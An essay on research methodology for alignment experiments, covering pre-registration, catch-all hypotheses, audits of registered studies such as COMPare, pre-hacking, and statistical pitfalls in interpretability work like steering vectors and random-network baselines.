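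When that happens, the inspector "shaves off" part of the catch-all's prior and gives it to the new hypothesis, as if she had thought of that hypothesis at the start. She then applies the old evidence to it. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. If she gives the contaminated-strips hypothesis the same prior as the careless-kitchen hypothesis, it ends up 3,125 times as probable. With a prior a hundred times smaller, it would still be about 31 times as probable.

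The car-repair team has much weaker evidence. Suppose it gives "technical subjects" half of the catch-all's prior of 0.05, and says that a result between 2% and 10% has a probability of 0.8 under this hypothesis. "Technical subjects" is then slightly less probable than "harm spreads". If the team instead gives the two hypotheses equal priors, "technical subjects" is 16 times as probable. The conclusion depends on the prior and the figure of 0.8, both of which the team chose after seeing the data.

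Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to introduce a new hypothesis outside their method, so a researcher using it can propose one tailored hypothesis after another. Standard Bayesians are guaranteed that, with enough data, their predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis if it was on their list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that open-minded Bayesians who follow Wenmackers and Romeijn lose this guarantee, because an endless stream of false hypotheses, each fitted to the latest data, can keep misleading them.

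The paper restores a version of the guarantee with a "forward-looking" rule, under which only data collected after someone proposes a new hypothesis can count in its favor. The rule would suit the car-repair team, which can easily collect more data. It seems too strict for the inspector, whose five positive tests are good evidence against the strips, but she could follow it with little effort by dipping a fresh strip from the same packet in sterile water.

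### Testing the whole list at once

Box thinks that a Bayesian comparison is the wrong tool for discovering that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. He divides statistical work into estimation, in which researchers assume a model and work out what the data imply, and criticism, in which they ask whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. He uses posteriors for estimation and the predictive distribution for criticism. The predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible result under the whole model, including its priors, and researchers can calculate it before they have any data.

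In one of his examples, a researcher is about to run ten trials and expects a success rate of about 20%, as confidently as if the estimate came from some 20 earlier trials. Eight of the ten succeed. The posterior now centres on 40%, which matches neither the researcher's expectation nor the data, but calculating it doesn't reveal a problem. The predictive distribution does, because under the model the probability of a result at least this unlikely was only 0.0013. The researcher should therefore doubt the model before using the posterior.

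The car-repair team can do the same with its three original hypotheses. It multiplies their priors (0.47, 0.32 and 0.21) by the probabilities they gave to a result between 2% and 10% (0.05, 0.05 and 0.02), then adds the products. The total is about 0.044, and the team can calculate it without saying what "something else" predicts. Box would also add the probabilities of any results that were less likely still.

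However, the check doesn't show what is wrong. The hypotheses may be false, the grader may be harsh, or the team may have been too optimistic when it chose 0.05. If the team had allowed for more grading errors and chosen 0.15 for all three hypotheses, the result would not have looked surprising. The check also allows forking paths, because Box lets researchers examine any feature of the data, including ones not in the plan.

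Box agrees partly with Mayo and partly with the Bayesians on whether results that never occurred should matter. He accepts the likelihood principle for estimation but says it doesn't apply to criticism, where the researcher has to ask what else the model could have produced. He objects to criticizing models only by comparing those already listed, because this assumes that scientists know every possibility and leaves no room for discovery.

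### Strong inference and the complete list

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, is more optimistic about lists of hypotheses. Platt, a biophysicist, attributed molecular biology's much faster progress than other fields to a routine. Researchers wrote down alternative hypotheses, devised an experiment in which each possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, ran it, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained. Platt compares this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at every fork.

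Ruling out hypotheses leads to the correct one only if it was on the list. Platt reports that the physicist Leo Szilard told a conference in 1958 that there were "only about 5 different ways, not 50" in which cells could make proteins. A few experiments can settle a question when theory narrows the options that far, but no theory does this for emergent misalignment.

A list of hypotheses can look complete and still leave one out. Platt mentions the question of whether single and double bonds alternate around the benzene ring or all the bonds are alike. There should be five compounds of a certain kind if the bonds alternate, but only three if they are alike. Chemists found three, but August Kekulé had proposed in 1872 that the bonds alternate and keep changing places, which would also explain that number.

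Platt knew that a better explanation may always come along later, and his routine returns to the first step after every experiment, so it would suit the car-repair team quite well. The 5% result counts against all three hypotheses, so the team should think of new ones. The blackboards Platt saw in Cambridge often had two or three explanations written under the latest result, or a short list of "What he did wrong". The team's version of that list would include the possibility that the grader was too harsh.

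Strong inference is more dangerous when a plan has a branch for every outcome but only two hypotheses. Suppose the team had written that 10% or more means "harm spreads" and anything less means "harm stays in car repair". With the 5% it observed, the team would have accepted the second hypothesis by elimination, even though none of the 10 harmful answers was about car repair and only 4 were about machinery.

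### Default rules and residual branches

A team can decide in advance how to handle results that fit none of its listed hypotheses, since no plan can list them all. Lin and Green (2016), in *Standard Operating Procedures*, propose that research groups write down default practices for problems that a study's own plan didn't anticipate. Study plans take a long time to write and still miss things. A group can write its defaults once and refer to them in every later study.

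Green's laboratory at Columbia University publishes its own set of defaults. Coppock, Green and Lin explain in *Green-Lab-SOP* that these apply only to analytic decisions that a plan leaves open. An alignment group's defaults might cover refusals, answers that the grader can't score, and a provider updating a model mid-study. A rule on refusals would have kept the car-repair team from choosing how to treat them after seeing its result.

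Coppock and colleagues call their rules a living document and ask anyone who cites it to give the version and date. Otherwise, a group could revise a default after seeing how it affected the result.

Default rules settle how to analyse the data, but not what to conclude from a result that no hypothesis predicted. For that, a plan needs a residual branch, written in advance for any result that fits no other branch. The team can commit itself to three things there:

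- **An action:** a second person regrades all 200 answers without knowing the totals.
- **A label:** the paper's abstract states that the result supported none of the registered hypotheses.
- **A follow-up:** the team sets aside money for 300 new questions and chooses their subjects before running them.

A residual branch can't contain an explanation, because no single hypothesis predicts everything the branch covers: 3%, 9%, a model that refuses everything, and results nobody has imagined. If the team had written "any other result means that harm spreads in part", it would have decided to keep a form of its hypothesis whatever happened. Like the catch-all, the branch makes no prediction, but the team can follow an instruction to regrade the answers without one.

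To leave enough for follow-up, Box suggests a rule of thumb of spending no more than a quarter of the time and money on the first experiment. Researchers know least at that point, and the results nearly always bring up something they hadn't considered. Box also describes an experiment that failed to raise the yield of a chemical product but revealed conditions that gave the same yield in half the time, which made a costly plant extension unnecessary. A residual branch should leave room for such discoveries while recording that the original prediction failed.

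A team could abuse a residual branch by making its other branches so narrow that nearly every result lands in the residual one and no hypothesis ever clearly fails. Savage thought the catch-all workable only if people could believe in good faith that it was rather improbable. A team can test that belief by registering how likely it thinks the residual branch is. If it registers 5% each time and 12 of its 40 studies end up there, its lists of hypotheses are too short, and the observed rate gives it a better figure for its next plan. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* defends a similar idea, that prior probabilities should reflect how often hypotheses of a given kind have succeeded.

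### Was the result really unforeseen?

A result can fall outside a plan because nobody could have expected it or because the authors didn't think hard enough. Afterwards it is difficult to tell which, since surprising results soon come to look obvious. Forecasts can settle the question if the team collects them before the data exist. (Before the first paper on emergent misalignment came out, its authors surveyed experts, who did not expect the finding.)

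Forecasters can also give a probability for a range of results without having an explanation for it, which the catch-all doesn't do. Suppose 20 outside researchers had, on average, put 35% on a rate between 2% and 10%. The car-repair team's three hypotheses gave that range only 4.4%, so the result would have surprised the team but not the field, and the plan would have been at fault. If the outsiders had also said 4%, it would have surprised the field too. The team would have to offer forecasters the whole range of outcomes, because those who can choose only among the three registered branches can't predict a result that none of them covers.

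Even when a result genuinely surprises a team, the surprise isn't evidence for the team's explanation. If anything, it is a reason to check the instruments first, as the food inspector did.

Language models could supply such forecasts with little effort, but there is little evidence yet on how well they would do it for alignment experiments. In one test in 2026, researchers took four recent AI safety papers, removed everything except the main finding, and asked seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI to guess the missing experiments. The models gave as many as 64 proposals per attempt. Together they guessed all eight for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed all involved inoculation prompting, a technique that trains a model on bad behaviour while explicitly asking for it, so that the model is less likely to behave badly when nobody asks.

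The test measured whether models can think of the right experiments, so a proposal counted as correct even if the model expected the opposite of what the researchers had found. It is still relevant to residual branches because it shows how incomplete a long list can be. For one paper, raising the number of proposals from 4 to 64 increased the models' combined total from three of nine items to seven. For the paper on which they did worst, the total stayed at two. A team that asks a model for 64 possible outcomes may therefore still need a residual branch.

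In this test, as in any forecast of a finished study, the models may have seen the results in their training data. The researchers asked the models whether they recognised the papers, and two said they recognised one of them. A critic pointed out that one of those two models had come out two months before that paper. When the researchers asked for the authors' names instead, none of the models could give any. Since models' answers about what they recognise are this unreliable, a team should collect a model's forecast before running the experiment, so that the result can't be in the training data.

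## What audits of pre-registered studies found

Residual branches and forecasts help only if the team accurately reports what its plan contained. The car-repair team could publish "harm spreads to technical subjects" in a paper that truthfully mentions a pre-registration, and few readers would open the plan and notice that the hypothesis isn't there. Medicine and psychology have used registration long enough that auditors have checked thousands of studies for differences between the plan and the paper. Other audits have counted how often registered hypotheses succeed, because if almost every published prediction comes true, researchers are probably leaving out their failures.

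### How often registered hypotheses succeed

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles but in only 44% of the registered reports.

A rate of 96% is too high to be an accurate record. Many studies aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that a fifth of such studies should fail to detect an effect even if every hypothesis is true. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias (the preference for publishing positive results), false positives from flexible analysis, or both.

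Registered reports may also test less likely hypotheses, because a team that half expects a null result has a good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. Some early registered reports were replications. For example, Nosek and Lakens (2014) assembled a special issue of *Social Psychology* with 15 articles that repeated important experiments.

If registered reports test less likely hypotheses, that could explain their 44% success rate, but it can't explain the 96% rate in standard articles. Tests with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate will succeed 44% of the time when about 46% of the hypotheses are true. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of those tests would succeed.

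If the less likely hypotheses are replications, publication bias may also help explain why they are less likely. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers. The typical replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, yet the findings held up for only about 49% of the papers. A registered report that repeats a published experiment may therefore have only an even chance of success, probably because many published effects are absent or exaggerated.

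The results also depend on what counts as success. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of their comparison, Scheel and colleagues counted a hypothesis as positive if the results supported it fully or partially. Partly falsified hypotheses therefore counted as successes, which makes a figure like 96% easier to reach.

Ordinary pre-registration, without peer review of the plan, has a weaker record. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, summarise three more comparisons from psychology. Two of these, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, combined ordinary pre-registrations with registered reports and found moderate differences. The third, by Van den Akker and colleagues, excluded registered reports, paired each pre-registered study with a related unregistered one, and found no difference. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports-science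 articles from 2024, 201 of them pre-registered. Wiseman and Watt's own study covered parapsychology, the search for psychic abilities.

| Comparison | Kind of pre-registration | Results counted | Positive, pre-registered | Positive, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | All formal hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
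| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | First hypothesis | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary | All formal analyses | about 68% | about 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Any | Articles with full support | 45% | 56% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans | All formal hypotheses | 16% | 47% |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. An article's first hypothesis is often the one its authors care about most, while a count of all analyses includes minor ones that may fail more often.

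Bennett and colleagues call the difference they found negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07. But V depends on the relative sizes of the groups, and pre-registered studies made up a ninth of those with a hypothesis. With equal groups, the same percentages would have given a V of about 0.11, which counts as "weak" on their scale. Hypotheses received no support in 28% of pre-registered studies, against 15% of the others. Counting partial support as success raises the success rate from 45% to 72% with pre-registration and from 56% to 85% without it.

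Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if psychic abilities don't exist, every positive result is an error of some kind. Administrators of the University of Edinburgh registry that Wiseman and Watt studied review the plans for confirmatory studies, and they asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt suggest that this scrutiny explains why the gap they found is so much larger than the one van den Akker and colleagues looked for. If so, review and a permanent public record can work even when no journal has promised to publish the result.

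The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Researchers chose whether to register, and those who submit to a strict registry may run more careful experiments anyway. Watt also helped found the registry. Even in the registry, the rate of 16% is three times what chance alone should produce, which Wiseman and Watt say could reflect flaws such as poor randomisation. Thirteen of the 53 confirmatory studies had no results, because eight had yet to report and the researchers had stopped the other five.

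### COMPare and the medical journals

To find out what happened within a study, auditors have to read the plan alongside the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance, and declare and explain any change made after the trial began. An outcome is something the trial measures, such as deaths within a year, and the primary outcome is the one that matters most.

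For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the start and used the registry entry if there was none. At least three people checked each assessment, which took between one and seven hours. The plans listed 97 primary outcomes, of which the papers reported 76% correctly. Four others appeared as secondary outcomes or in some other form, and 19 didn't appear at all. The plans also listed 818 secondary outcomes, of which the papers reported 55% correctly. The papers added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

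The team didn't count a changed outcome as an error if the trial's paper declared the change, and it didn't judge whether the reason was a good one. It followed the same rule when, at the end of the project, it added two outcomes that weren't in its own protocol: the number of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the number with a pre-trial protocol available online. The team's paper names and explains both additions. Each of the 365 undeclared outcomes would have passed if the trial's paper had done the same.

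The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) rejected all 20 of its letters, though its trials had the best record on primary outcomes, with 96% reported correctly. *JAMA* rejected all 11. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all five of its letters online, and the *BMJ* published both of its letters online. The *BMJ* also issued the only formal correction to a trial's outcomes.

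The editors gave several reasons for resisting, and Goldacre and colleagues answered each of them:

| Editors' objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| *Annals*: nobody can design a trial perfectly at the outset | CONSORT allows changes if the paper declares them |
| *Annals*: registry entries are often vague or out of date | The team used them only when it found no public protocol from before the trial, and none of the five *Annals* trials had one |
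| *Annals*: the discrepancies did not alter the trials' interpretation | CONSORT makes no such exception, and a permissive culture lets misleading cases through |
| *NEJM* and *JAMA*: there is no room for every outcome | Their papers had room for averages of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared new ones |
| *NEJM*: interested readers can compare the documents themselves | The comparison takes one to seven hours per trial |
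| *JAMA*: the letters were repetitive and lacked detail | The team removed the repetition and listed every outcome, but *JAMA* still published none |

*NEJM* also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, all six criticisms were mistaken. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

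Goldacre and colleagues took part in this dispute, so their verdict on it isn't independent. But they published their coding sheets for every trial, and trial authors, who had strong reason to look for errors, found only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies. The editors' best point is that a discrepancy isn't the same as bias. COMPare followed CONSORT in counting each time point at which a trial measured something as a separate outcome, so one schedule change could produce several discrepancies. It also didn't calculate how many of the changes made a treatment look better.

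In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from the researchers who ran the trials. Twenty teams answered the published letters, but only eight clearly acknowledged a discrepancy. Some argued that readers should trust them to decide what to report.

The team that ran the PATHWAY-2 trial said it had published its analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires authors to declare changes made after a trial begins. The PATHWAY-2 team's point was reasonable. Until the unblinding, nobody analysing the data knows which patients received the drug, so it is hard to pick outcomes that favour it. The paper should still give the date of any change, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it was made before or after the researchers saw the results.

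### Discrepancies in the wider literature

COMPare covered five journals over six weeks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review by the TARG Meta-Research Group, combined 89 audits, nearly all from medicine. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% have one in a secondary outcome. These ranges are for the average across audits, and a new audit of primary outcomes could find anything from 10% to 68%.

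The review was meant to count undisclosed departures from plans made in advance, but many of the audits didn't record whether authors had disclosed a change or registered in time. In the audits that did record disclosure, only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

The evidence that researchers switch outcomes to obtain significant results is fairly weak. In the audits that examined this, 49% to 66% of discrepancies favoured a significant result. In a smaller set of audits covering 405 studies, those with discrepancies were no more likely to report significant results than those without. Carelessness may therefore account for many of the changes, but a reader who sees only the final paper can't tell whether an omission was careless or deliberate.

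In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked whether the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* had followed their plans. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, such as a sample size or an analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose.

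The undisclosed changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12). Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation wherever there was reasonable doubt, and they showed their assessments to the articles' authors. They disclosed that they hadn't pre-registered the audit.

The audits counted trivial and serious deviations alike. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and reported it. In another, other researchers excluded four people who hadn't followed the instructions, although their plan had no rule for this, and reported that including the four changed none of the results. Both disclosures took only a few sentences. The second is more useful because readers can also see whether the deviation affected the results.

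Changes to the hypotheses are more worrying for anyone judging a post hoc category. Bennett and colleagues cite an audit of 459 registered psychology studies, in which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added one that wasn't in the plan. Adding a hypothesis does no harm if the paper labels it as exploratory.

Bennett and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 134 pre-registered articles with the registrations. In 80 cases the registration contained no hypothesis, and in 13 it contained a different one, so 69% of the published hypotheses had not been pre-registered. Another 12 articles had registered a hypothesis but were published without one, and in seven of those the data hadn't supported it. Bennett and colleagues can't say how much of this was deliberate. Some journals ask for a hypothesis, so authors may have added one to satisfy the guidelines.

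Bennett and colleagues had pre-registered their own study, and they list their changes to the plan. They had planned to analyse four tiers of journals separately, but the lowest tier published too few articles, so they merged it with the tier above. They also ran the analysis they had planned and put it in a supplement.

### Who compares the plan with the paper

Peer reviewers could catch undisclosed changes before publication, but most don't look for them. In one survey of people who review clinical trials, about a third said they examined registrations. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of 201 pre-registered articles in the *PLOS* journals, which publish some of their review reports. In that study, 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the pre-registration, and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript.

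Giving peer reviewers a study's registration details doesn't seem to be enough to reduce discrepancies. The TARG review mentions a trial in which medical journals did this, and it found no effect. For *Discrepancy review* (2022), the same group then tried having a dedicated discrepancy reviewer compare each manuscript with its registration and write recommendations for the authors. The researchers invited 18 journals to take part. Five agreed, but only two sent manuscripts, 21 in total.

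The journals published 12 of the manuscripts. Their authors fully addressed 31 of the reviewers' 59 comments and partly addressed another 10. Three manuscripts accounted for 13 of the 17 ignored comments. Because this was a feasibility study without a control group, nobody knows how many of the problems the authors would have fixed without the comments.

In the study, the first version of the check used an 18-item checklist and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial and 210 minutes for a plan on the Open Science Framework, a general-purpose registry. A shorter version with eight guiding questions reduced these medians to 28 and 50 minutes. When two people reviewed the same manuscript, their written reports mostly agreed on the substantial discrepancies, but they often rated the seriousness of a problem differently. Many registrations were also too imprecise to check. For example,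 a reviewer can't check how researchers treated missing data against a plan that doesn't say how they will treat it.

### A retracted paper on replicability

Even leading advocates of pre-registration can get this wrong. In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, who also co-wrote *The Preregistration Revolution*, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Neuroscience News reported that four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using large samples, careful replication and pre-registration. The paper concluded that such practices make high replicability possible.

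Two other researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, submitted a critique, and the journal investigated for more than seven months (Jessica Hullman, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). The journal then retracted the paper. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reproduces the central passage of the retraction notice, published as Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues' *Retraction Note*. The paper had claimed pre-registration, but no plan included the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title. The notice also mentions misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

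These faults concern how the authors reached their general conclusion and don't show that the 16 findings are false. But a claim about all the experiments together isn't pre-registered just because each experiment was. An alignment team could make the same mistake by registering ten fine-tuning experiments, noticing a pattern across them, and calling the pattern a pre-registered result.

### Registering the design most likely to succeed

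Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that even perfect plans, followed exactly, would leave a serious problem. Journals prefer to publish novel results, so a team gains by finding something that differs from earlier work. Results also often depend on small choices of design and analysis, several of which may be equally defensible. A team can therefore choose, before registering, the version most likely to give a publishable answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

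The choice of placebo is one example. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients who take one may guess that they are on the drug. If the placebo also dries the mouth, more patients in the control group will believe they received the drug, and the drug's apparent benefit may shrink. Researchers who want a large effect can register a plain sugar pill as the placebo, follow the plan, and disclose everything.

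Maziarz is most concerned about problems across whole fields. If 20 honest teams test a treatment that does nothing, about one should get a false positive at the usual 5% significance threshold. If each team also varies the design in search of something new, the field accumulates careful, pre-registered studies that contradict one another.

Maziarz accepts that pre-registration makes it harder to adjust an analysis after seeing the data, and quotes a study of economics experiments in which Brodeur and colleagues found that sufficiently detailed plans can reduce this practice. The argument also depends on the assumption that conflicting results are a failure. Some conflicts arise because an effect depends on the study design, and precise registrations can help show where, but only if the registry also contains the studies that found no effect.

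### What carries over to alignment research

Pre-hacking is easier with language models than with people because a team can cheaply run the whole experiment in private before registering it. A researcher who had already run Vaccaro's anchoring simulation could have registered a specification that produced strong anchoring and "predicted" that result. An audit comparing the plan with the paper would find no discrepancy.

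The audits also give little reason to trust a study just because it is called "pre-registered". Researchers in medicine and psychology left out planned hypotheses and added new ones even when their plans were in public registries. An alignment team that keeps its plan in its own repository faces less outside scrutiny than they did. Its plan is more like the ordinary pre-registrations that van den Akker and colleagues studied than like a registered report, so the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found doesn't show what such a plan achieves.

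The exact rates of discrepancy don't transfer to alignment experiments either. They come mostly from clinical trials, which usually have one or two primary outcomes and a registry with a set place to enter them. An alignment plan may contain a dozen predictions, several graders and a branch for each result, so there is more to change or forget. Some common reasons for deviating will be rarer, because a model can't drop out halfway through or turn up as an extra participant beyond the planned number, but changes of model version or grader will take their place.

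Publication bias may also work differently in alignment research. Researchers can post a null result online without an editor's permission, so a journal's promise to publish matters less to them than to psychologists. But they still have to decide whether to write up a failed experiment, and many will probably just run another.

Checking the numbers, at least, should take less work. If the plan includes the analysis code and the team publishes the model's answers, anyone can run the registered analysis and compare the output with the paper. Running the code won't show whether "harm spreads to technical subjects" was in the plan, because hypotheses and branches are written in ordinary language. Somebody has to read both documents, which took the discrepancy reviewers between half an hour and an hour with their shorter method. The car-repair team could spare readers this work by stating next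 to the claim that its plan didn't mention technical subjects.

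## Pre-registration in interpretability experiments

The car-repair team has so far studied only what its model writes. To find out why some answers are harmful, the team has to look inside the model, which involves many more choices. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and passes them through a series of steps called layers.

Suppose the model has 32 layers and gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 car-repair questions. The team averages the activity behind the harmful answers, subtracts the average behind the harmless ones, and calls the difference the "bad-advice direction". It registers the prediction that subtracting this direction at layer 16 will at least halve the harmful answers, to 30 or fewer. The result is 48. The prediction has failed, but changing any one of six choices would rescue it (the numbers are again invented):

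| Choice | Registered version | A change that turns failure into success |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 16 | Try all 32 and report layer 21, which leaves 29 harmful answers |
| Component | The layer's whole output | Alter only the part that moves information between words, which leaves 27 |
| Prompts | All 100 questions | Keep the 40 that ask for instructions, where harmful answers fall from 26 to 12 |
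| Intervention | Subtract the direction once | Subtract three times as much, which leaves 22 because many answers turn into gibberish |
| Baseline | The unaltered model, with 60 | The model with the direction added, which gives 96 |
| Success metric | Number of harmful answers | The grader's average severity score, which falls from 3.0 to 1.4 |

A team choosing among 32 layers, three components and eight intervention strengths has 768 possible versions of its experiment, even before it varies the prompts, the baseline or the metric. The team could defend most of these versions, since nobody knows beforehand which layer matters.

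The way data is prepared can reverse a result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the internal representations of language models resemble those of image models. In one family of language models, the resemblance tended to grow with model size under one standard way of preparing the data (a trend of 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1) and to shrink under another (−1.00). They had registered one method as primary and the other as secondary, so they reported both results.

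### Why plausible stories are easy to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

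The paper's own tests use probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a model's activity. In one test, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an older language model. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then gave BERT 100 different sets of random weights and trained probes on each version. At no layer did the probes on the real BERT do significantly better than those on the random versions. This can happen because even a random network passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" is a strong clue that the review is negative.

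Other findings held up in weaker form. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In a small model called Pythia-160m, probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of that information was already in the vectors the model assigns to words before its first layer, but the model's last layers added significantly more than random layers did. Comparing against random networks therefore separates what a network computes from what was already in its input.

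The test behind these comparisons is simple. If researchers analyse B random networks and r of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided none of them matches the real one.

Random networks can't reveal every false explanation, because several explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In the paper's smallest example, two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A researcher who switches off B finds that A is enough and reports A as the mechanism, while another who switches off A reports B. Pre-registration would not help either of them, because both predictions would come true. The problem shows up only when someone forces A on while the input is off. The output then comes on, which couldn't happen if B alone controlled it.

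### Twelve predictions about function vectors

If a prompt lists a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small" and ends with "tall", a language model will usually answer "short". The examples change the model's internal activity, and a function vector is an attempt to capture that change. Researchers record the activity h at one layer for prompts with examples and for the same prompts without them, and subtract the averages:

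v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples).

They then give the model a prompt without examples, replace h with h + αv, where α sets the steering strength, and check whether the model does the task.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested such vectors on 12 tasks and six models, with eight wordings of the prompt for each task. Before running any model, Nadaf wrote down a range for the accuracy on each task. All 12 results, averaged over the models, came out above their ranges. The table shows seven of them, with averages of the paper's figures for the same models without a vector:

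| Task | Predicted with vector | No vector, no examples | No vector, five examples | Observed with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.958 |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.914 |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.856 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.473 |
| Give the first letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.632 |
| Reverse a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.126 |
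| Reverse the sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.112 |

Nadaf calls the grid of predictions conservative and marks six as falsified and the other six as "partially confirmed (slightly above)". That label is too generous for the last task, where the result is more than twice the upper limit. A result outside the predicted range is a failed prediction unless the plan defines how large a near miss may be.

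Twelve misses in the same direction suggest a common cause. If each miss had been equally likely to go either way, all 12 would fall on the same side only about once in 2,000 times. One likely cause is that the predicted ranges were too low for the models' existing ability. The models could already form 62% of the plurals without help, so the prediction of 30–50% was too low before anyone added a vector. Predicting the gain over that baseline would have been more informative about function vectors.

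The scoring also pushed the results up, because Nadaf reports accuracy at whichever layer and strength worked best. Suppose a vector does nothing, and the model gets 3% of 50 questions right on average at every setting. With eight strengths, as in the study, and 16 layers, there are 128 settings. If they were independent, the best of them would score about 11%, which is what Nadaf found for reversing sentiment. The real settings shared the same questions, so selection probably added less. Selection can't explain a result like 47.3% for capitalising.

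### Is a larger effect than predicted a partial falsification?

The meaning of a result above the predicted range depends on where the upper limit came from. If it came from a theory that a vector can carry only part of an instruction, so that accuracy can't pass 50%, then an accuracy of 96% refutes the theory. If the limit was a guess about how good the models are, the result refutes only the guess. Readers can't tell which it was from the range alone.

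Nadaf's predicted ranges also imply an order, with retrieving facts and words near the top and manipulating letters near the bottom. In an exploratory calculation, ranking the tasks by the midpoint of each range gives a correlation of about 0.74 with the observed ranking. This is a partial falsification, because the tasks largely followed the predicted order even though the predicted levels were wrong. Summarizing the result as "the vectors worked better than expected" would be misleading, since it presents 12 failed predictions as a success.

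### What the failed controls measure

A negative control is a case in which a method should find nothing. If it finds something, either the method responds to the wrong thing or the case was a poor choice. Nadaf reports that two of three negative controls, capitalising and giving the first letter, failed. In the paper's list of tasks, however, the first-letter task is a "boundary test" and the third negative control is reversing sentiment. All three controls on that list exceeded their ranges, though only capitalising did so by a wide margin.

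Capitalising was probably a poor choice of task. After five examples, the Llama and Gemma models capitalised 86–100% of words, and the vectors worked on these models. The two Mistral models capitalised only 8% after the same examples, and the vectors had almost no effect on them. The vectors therefore seem to have brought out an ability that some of the models already had, contrary to the assumption in the plan. Nadaf suggests that these models learned to manipulate letters by matching patterns instead of working letter by letter. That may be right, but Nadaf proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

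The first-letter result casts more doubt on the measure. The vector gave twice the accuracy of five examples, even though it was derived from the effect of such examples. For this task, the scorer searched the model's output for the correct answer as a string. If it accepted the letter anywhere, a model that only repeated "apple" would get credit for "a". The vector did favour single letters on one Llama model, which is some evidence against this explanation. Reading the outputs would show whether it is right. A random vector of the same length would have been a better control for all 12 tasks, because it carries no instruction.

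A control with shuffled colours also kept the study from reporting a false finding on all six models. Nadaf trained a stronger probe to read the colour of an object from the models' activity, and the right colour was among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time. An identical probe trained on shuffled colours scored 88–99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by always guessing common ones.

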